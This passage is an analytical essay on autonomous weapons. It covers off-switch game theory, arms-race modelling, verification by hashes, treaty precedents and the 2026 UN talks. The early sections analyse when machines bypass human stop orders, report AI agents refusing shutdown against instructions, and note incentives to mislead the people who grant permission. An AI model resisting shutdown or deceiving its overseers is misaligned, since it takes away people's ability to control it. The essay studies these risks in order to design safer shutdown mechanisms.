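In the original model, the worse a mistake would be, the less likely the person is to make it. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, considered this unrealistic and allowed for any pattern of error. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado is an example in their favor, since it made the wrong decision with lives at stake. If automation bias leads an operator to approve everything, deferring is worth exactly as much as acting, which is −2 for the unsure robot.

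A machine may also stop deferring as it learns. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, kept the original model of human error and assumed that the machine's estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. They showed that it defers only if

|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β

where β measures how erratic the person is. With σ = 10 and β = 5, the limit is 10, so a machine that expects an action to be worth 8 will ask first. If more data halves σ to 5, the limit falls to 2.5 and the same machine acts alone.

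Designers could deliberately keep the machine unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful. Their model also includes no penalty for waiting, though waiting could be the worst choice for a ship with 33 seconds before a missile hits.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) objects that the machine may have reason to distrust the answer it gets, because noise could corrupt the message or the user could lie. In his example, an AI assistant could book a hotel whose value to its user lies anywhere from −10 to 90, all equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if the answer is reliable. If the answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better not to ask.

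In war, the enemy may also send forged stop orders. An army wants its drones to reject these, but a planning program that treats stop orders as possible tricks has a reason to disregard real ones. It would be safer to check the order's digital signature in a separate component and prevent the planner from influencing whether the drone obeys.

Neth also doubts that real AI systems would follow the model's rules for making decisions and updating beliefs. A system designed to give extra weight to the worst case may sometimes do better, by its own standards, by avoiding new information. He notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such rules. This makes the model's predictions, whether reassuring or alarming, less reliable for language models.

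A machine may have reason to bypass even a person who never errs if it has information the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that helps a user delete files. Only the user knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, and only the program knows which of them the deletion code fits. If the program always asks before running the code, the average result is worth 1. If it runs the older code without asking, and asks only about the newer code, which might crash the computer, the average is 1.75. The program therefore does better by bypassing the user half the time, even though the two have the same goal.

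A drone near its target may know more about the scene than its operator does, while the operator may know about a ceasefire that the drone doesn't. Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information can sometimes make the machine defer less, so sending the operator more video could make the drone less likely to defer.

Checking each drone in a swarm separately isn't enough. Agrawal and colleagues found that two machines that would each defer alone may not defer together. The pair is safe if the value of both acting equals the sum of their separate values, but the values of military attacks often don't add up this way. For example, destroying both of the bridges an army could retreat across would trap it, while destroying only one may achieve little.

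### Weapons in use and weapons run by general models

Weapons now in use probably don't have goals that would lead them to resist being stopped. Armies and manufacturers publish little about their software, so this judgement is based on how the weapons work. A radar-hunting munition compares signals with a stored description, and terminal guidance keeps turning a drone towards its target. Each has a goal only in the sense that a thermostat does. Like MuZero, neither seems to need information about its operator or the possibility of a stop order. Wängberg and colleagues list a lack of such information among the proposed ways to keep a machine from resisting.

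Software that learns by trial and error could be harder to judge. Suppose a drone scores nothing on any training flight in which a stop order reaches it, and the orders reach it only over open ground. Training would favour routes through valleys, even if the software had no information about stop orders. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning methods can avoid this kind of effect, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note.

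A general AI model in charge of weapons would have the information needed to resist being stopped, because its training text covers radio links, off switches and chains of command. It can also make plans with many steps, so it might have the means. Whether it resisted would depend largely on its goal. Agrawal and colleagues report that researchers have observed AI agents built on language models refusing to shut down in order to complete a goal, even against explicit instructions.

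This concern is separate from Anthropic's claim that such models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A more reliable model would make fewer ordinary mistakes, but a more capable model with the wrong goal would be better at avoiding a stop order.

Carey argues that shutdown systems should rely on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have verified. On a weapon, this could be a separate circuit that cuts power to the firing mechanism unless it keeps receiving signed permission from a person. If the model could not alter the circuit or forge the signature, it would gain nothing by flying out of range, because that would disarm the weapon. The model might still gain by misleading the person who gives permission. Garber and colleagues cite theoretical work in which an AI system has an incentive to tamper with what people can observe.

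An army that wants its drones to keep attacking when they are jammed would have to leave out such a circuit, even if a general model were flying them.

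## Would removing weapons hold if rivals kept theirs?

A drone that becomes harmless when its link fails is at a disadvantage against one that keeps attacking, and a drone with no warhead is at a greater disadvantage. Supporters of armed autonomy therefore argue that restraint works only if everyone practises it, and that their rivals won't. The strength of this argument depends partly on how much armed machines harm the side that owns them.

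### Two rivals and the cost of accidents

Suppose two rival countries must each decide whether to arm their autonomous machines or abstain, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows one country's result in each case. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Rival abstains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Country abstains | 3 | −2 |
| Country arms | 4 | 1 |

If only one of two rival countries arms, it gains a military advantage and leaves the other exposed. If both arm, the advantages cancel out and both have paid for an arms race.

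With these payoffs, a country should arm whether or not its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival abstains and 1 instead of −2 if the rival arms. Both therefore arm and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if neither had armed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the rivalry argument usually goes no further.

But armed machines that people can't stop may also shoot down their owner's aircraft or start a fight nobody wanted. Let c be the harm such accidents do to a country that arms. Arming alone is then worth 4 − c, and arming alongside the rival is worth 1 − c.

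- If c is below 1, arming is always better. With c at 0.5, arming beats abstaining by 3.5 to 3 if the rival abstains and by 0.5 to −2 if the rival arms.
- If c is between 1 and 3, each country does best to copy the other. With c at 2, abstaining is better if the rival abstains (3 against 2), but arming is better if the rival arms (−1 against −2). Mutual restraint and mutual arming are both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone.
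- If c is above 3, abstaining is always better. With c at 4, arming is worth 0 or −3, depending on the rival, while abstaining is worth 3 or −2.

When c is between 1 and 3, a country's better choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to abstain. If it thinks the rival will abstain with probability p, abstaining is worth 5p − 2 on average and arming is worth 3p + 1 − c. Abstaining is therefore better when p is greater than (3 − c) ÷ 2. That threshold is 75% when c is 1.5 and 25% when c is 2.5.

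The rivalry argument is stronger the more reliably people can stop armed machines.

This complicates the case for keeping the weapons and improving the off switch. If two countries are both abstaining with c at 2, each gets 3. If a better off switch then cuts c to 0.5, each has a reason to arm, and both end up with 0.5. But if both had already armed, the same improvement would raise their results from −1 to 0.5. Better off switches therefore seem clearly useful in a war where both sides already use armed drones, but they could leave countries that are still holding back worse off.

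A government also counts only the harm it cares about. If accidents do harm worth 4 but the government ignores the 80% that falls on foreign civilians, its c is 0.8 and it will arm. Patriot's mistakes in 2003 killed allied airmen, and American commanders changed how they used the system. The drone that killed three people at Zaporizhzhia did no harm to the army that launched it. Compensation, prosecutions or sanctions could make governments take more of this harm into account.

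One careless government can be enough to lead both to arm. If its c is 0.5, it will arm whatever its rival does. A more careful rival with a c of 2 then does better by arming too, even though both could have had a payoff of 3.

### What the game leaves out

The game has one round, but real rivals watch each other for years. Suppose both abstain until one arms, after which both stay armed for good. With c at 0, a cheat gains 1 in the first round (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Restraint is the better choice as long as each country values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. If the cheating goes unnoticed for five rounds, that minimum rises from a third to about 80%. Long-term rivals can therefore restrain each other even when the risk of accidents doesn't deter them, provided they discover cheating soon enough.

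The payoffs would also differ in the middle of a war. A country that abstains while an invader arms might lose territory, so its payoff could be −10 instead of −2. It would then do better to arm unless c exceeded 11. Ukraine is close to this situation, and it seems unlikely to give up a weapon that works at any plausible accident rate.

Countries also have more than two options. An army that doesn't let machines choose targets can still use piloted drones, fibre-optic drones and terminal guidance. If those raise its payoff against a fully armed rival from −2 to 0, abstaining becomes the better choice whenever c is above 1, whatever the rival does. That makes a partial ban much easier to keep than a total one. It also fits the evidence from Ukraine, where most of the measured benefit came from software that steers a drone to a target its pilot has picked.

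The game has only two players, but a real government may trust one neighbour and fear another. The game also leaves out armed groups that would not sign any agreement and can buy the same small computers. The value of c might also be higher when both sides arm, because two automatic systems could react to each other's errors faster than either crew could step in. Nobody has measured c for any country, so the game can show what the argument depends on but not who is right.

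### Checking the software on an ordinary drone

Inspectors under Cold War arms treaties could count missile launchers. Autonomous weapons would be much harder to inspect because two drones with the same camera, computer and warhead may differ only in their software, which determines whether a drone that loses contact with its pilot flies home or looks for a target to attack. An army could show inspectors drones that fly home, then install the attack software later the same day.

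Tracking purchases would reveal little, because the computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones were ordinary commercial ones. Investigators could work out what those drones did, but an army that wanted to hide its methods could encrypt the software and fit an antenna it never used.

Letting inspectors read the source code would help, but few armies would agree. The code shows what the drone recognises and how it copes with interference, which is what an enemy needs to know to fool it.

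Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban, suggested a way round this in 2013. An armed force would keep a sealed record of each attack, showing what the operator saw and decided. It would hand over only a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the record. Changing even one video frame would produce a different hash. If somebody later questioned an attack, the force could open that one record, and inspectors could recalculate the hash to check that nobody had altered it.

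This would protect secrets until there was a complaint, and a missing record would be suspicious. However, an inspector has to know that an attack happened before asking for its record. A hash also can't show that the record was honest when the force made it. For example, an officer could film someone pressing a disconnected button.

The same technique could apply to the software. A government would deposit a hash of the version it had declared, and inspectors would compare it with a hash of the software they found on a drone. A tamper-resistant chip in the drone could report the hash of the software it was running, though inspectors would have to trust the chip, which the inspected country may have supplied.

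Investigators can check wrecked drones for forbidden software without the owner's cooperation. If 5% of an army's drones carried the software and investigators examined 50 at random, they would have about a 92% chance of finding it in at least one (1 − 0.95^50). Crashed drones are not a random sample, and a drone can erase its memory on impact, so the real chance would be lower. This method also works only after a war has begun.

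Rules about hardware are easier to check than a rule that a person must approve each shot. An inspector can see whether a ground robot has a gun mount, or whether a long-range attack drone has any means of receiving an order. This is an advantage of removing weapons, though a smaller one for flying drones, since a drone that can carry a parcel can usually carry a grenade.

Verification may not need to be perfect. A country only needs to catch cheating before it becomes dangerous, and a few secret autonomous drones would not win a war. But a software update could spread autonomy through a fleet, so a small violation could become a large one overnight. A country that keeps its promise can also use this speed. If it has suitable drones in storage, it can update them within days, so it doesn't need to arm in advance out of fear.

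### Blinding lasers and landmines

Governments banned blinding laser weapons in October 1995, before any army had used them widely. The ban is a protocol to the CCW and covers lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to unaided eyes. It still allows lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, even though these can injure eyes by accident. The Pentagon had been developing lasers that could blind people but changed its policy that year. The United States, Russia and China all joined the protocol, which has no inspection system.

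The ban on blinding lasers has largely held, which shows that countries sometimes give up a weapon without being able to inspect one another, even when the permitted and forbidden versions use similar technology. But blinding lasers offered little that armies couldn't get from guns and shells. In the game, arming alone would then be worth perhaps 2.5 instead of 4, so abstaining would be the better reply to an abstaining rival, even with c at 0.

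Autonomous weapons are more useful than blinding lasers, so the laser ban is a closer precedent for banning only the least useful of them than for banning them all. The ICRC's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons aimed at people may be one such limited ban, because, as Scharre noted, an operator usually has time to approve a shot at someone on foot.

The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines banned a weapon that many armies already owned and valued. More than 160 countries joined, and together they destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the treaty still held among its members for more than two decades, so a ban can last a long time without the largest military powers.

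Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where it has laid mines on a huge scale, then led five countries that border Russia to leave the treaty. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving because the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland announced in April that it planned to leave too. The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

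Ukraine, a member, tried to suspend its obligations in July 2025, but the treaty has no procedure for suspension. It also prevents a country from completing its withdrawal during an armed conflict, when the country may most want to leave.

The withdrawals partly support the rivalry argument. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in, as did the great majority of members. The five countries that withdrew shared a hostile neighbour that had never accepted the ban. A rule on autonomous weapons that Russia rejected would put them in the same position, and they would probably be reluctant to accept it.

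Rearming would also be quicker than it is with mines, because a country that has kept piloted attack drones might need only new software to make them autonomous. A country that has destroyed its mines needs factories, storage and months of production before it has a minefield.

### The talks up to 2025

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014, and a formal group of experts has met since 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. In 2023 they asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots.

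That phrase let governments work on the same text whether or not they wanted a treaty. The Dutch chair wrote a series of drafts from 2024 onwards. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so the size of the majority is clear even when a few states object. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to four, with 11 abstentions. A year later it passed another by 166 to three, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a further resolution by 156 to five, with eight abstentions. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution but voted with Russia against this one.

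The committee returned to the subject in October 2026, when 163 states called for the negotiation of an instrument, according to an ICRC statement carried by Anews. Such resolutions aren't binding, and some of the 163 may support negotiations but hope for a weak treaty.

### The experts' report of September 2026

The experts had until 4 September 2026 to finish their work. That day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that it was uncertain whether they would agree, but they adopted a report by consensus. The chair dated the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch said the session ended in the early hours of the 5th.

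Agreement came only after the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. These removals were in addition to the cuts that Human Rights Watch had criticised, though the deactivation clause probably survived.

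The lost requirement would have put a person between the software's choice of target and the attack. It would have seriously constrained drones that find their own targets after losing their link, but had much less effect on drones whose pilots have already chosen the target. Governments that hope to gain an advantage from the first kind of drone have an obvious reason to object.

Even so, Human Rights Watch considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations, and counted 76 states that wanted to start them, up from 42 a year earlier. That was a majority of the 128 states, but the CCW decides by consensus, so it was not enough to start negotiations.

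### What governments wanted in November

The CCW's parties hold a Review Conference about every five years. The seventh was scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 in Geneva, and its main task was to decide what should follow the experts' report. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had originally wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to the Associated Press article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

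Reuters described the other main positions on the opening day in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, published in The Straits Times. The table compares them with the campaigners' request and with what the conference agreed.

| Who | Time allowed | Would the result be binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners | One year | Yes |
| Chair of the conference | Two years | Yes |
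| Britain, Germany and France | Not reported | Left open |
| United States | Five years | No |
| Final agreement | Two years | Left open |

Israel joined the United States and Russia in arguing that existing law was enough. Russia had not publicly stated a position on the mandate before the conference. A senior Western diplomat told Reuters that Russia planned to stop the European Union, an observer, from speaking.

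### One word at four in the morning

Disputes over procedure took up much of the week. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, regretted that these disputes had also kept the conference from reviewing how countries were carrying out the treaty's existing rules.

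The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that the talks had run over time by Friday evening and that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. Diplomats then argued for hours over a handful of words, finishing after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

One of the disputed words was "negotiate". Some delegations had objected to it, according to Julien Thoeni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays his explanation from the Swiss broadcaster RTS, gives the replacement as "develop". The Associated Press and Nakamitsu both used "elaborate". The difference probably comes from translation, because RTS broadcasts in French and *élaborer* can mean either.

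A United Nations mandate to "elaborate" a text can lead to a treaty. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the treaty in 2024. But that committee was told from the start to produce a convention. The Geneva mandate refers to an instrument and leaves its legal force open, so the delegations that opposed a treaty can continue to oppose one for two more years.

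Press accounts agree on the result but assign blame differently. Reuters attributes the weaker outcome mainly to Russia, while listing the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. In the Associated Press story, activists accuse both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, but say Russia did most of the obstructing during the week. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP story, describes countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, as reluctant.

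These accounts are compatible. Russia apparently did the most to delay the meetings, but the United States had openly proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding text. If Russia had dropped its objections, that alone would not have produced a treaty mandate.

The figures for support differ because they measure different things. Reuters counts about 100 of the 128 countries in the CCW as favouring binding rules. The October vote was open to all UN members, and 163 states voted for a resolution. The 76 states in September had backed a particular text as a basis for negotiation.

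Thoeni and Nakamitsu both called the outcome a "significant achievement", and Nakamitsu pointed out that a binding agreement was still possible. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group, called it "pushing the can down the road". A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

The diplomat's description seems fair. The result is closest to the British, German and French proposal. The United States gave up its five-year timetable and its insistence that the text be non-binding from the outset, while the larger group gave up the promise of a treaty. After more than ten years of discussion, governments now have an instruction to produce an instrument, but they still have no rule that would stop any drone.

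Governments will decide under the same consensus rule, whatever the experts recommend about the instrument's legal force. Any protocol they agree on will bind only the countries that accept it, so Russia or the United States could let the others adopt it and not join. Both may prefer to block it because a treaty that most countries have accepted can still put pressure on the rest, for example by making it harder to buy parts or to fight alongside allies who have joined.

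### A treaty outside the convention

Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the CCW. Such a process has produced treaties before. In 1996 the CCW's members could agree only on restrictions on landmines, so Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate separately. They signed a treaty banning landmines in December 1997, about 14 months later.

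Norway did the same for cluster munitions after talks under the CCW stalled in 2006, and governments adopted that ban in May 2008. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) records that the ban's members were still meeting in the autumn of 2026, in Laos. But Lithuania had left in March 2025, again because of Russia.

Governments could also go through the General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the international arms trade. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions. A similar vote on autonomous weapons could probably succeed if most of the 163 states kept their position.

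Moving the talks out of the CCW would remove the veto and allow a stricter text. Negotiators could restore the human review of targets that the experts lost in September, and set firm numbers for self-destruct mechanisms, as governments did for scattered mines in 1996. But Russia, the United States and Israel would probably not take part, and many of the other countries that make these weapons might not either.

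Such a treaty would change little between Russia and Ukraine, but it could still matter elsewhere, because most countries do not face an armed rival that rejects all limits. Two neighbours that mildly distrust each other might both prefer restraint if each could count on the other to do the same, and a treaty would let them commit to it. Members could also refuse to make or export the forbidden weapons, so fewer of them would reach police forces and armed groups.

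Negotiators could protect cautious countries by delaying the treaty's start until certain named states had joined, so that no member would have to forgo the weapons alone. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires 44 listed countries to ratify it first, and thirty years later it has still not entered into force. Poland and Finland would find it much safer to sign a treaty on autonomous weapons that could not start without Russia, but Russia would regain the power to block the treaty.
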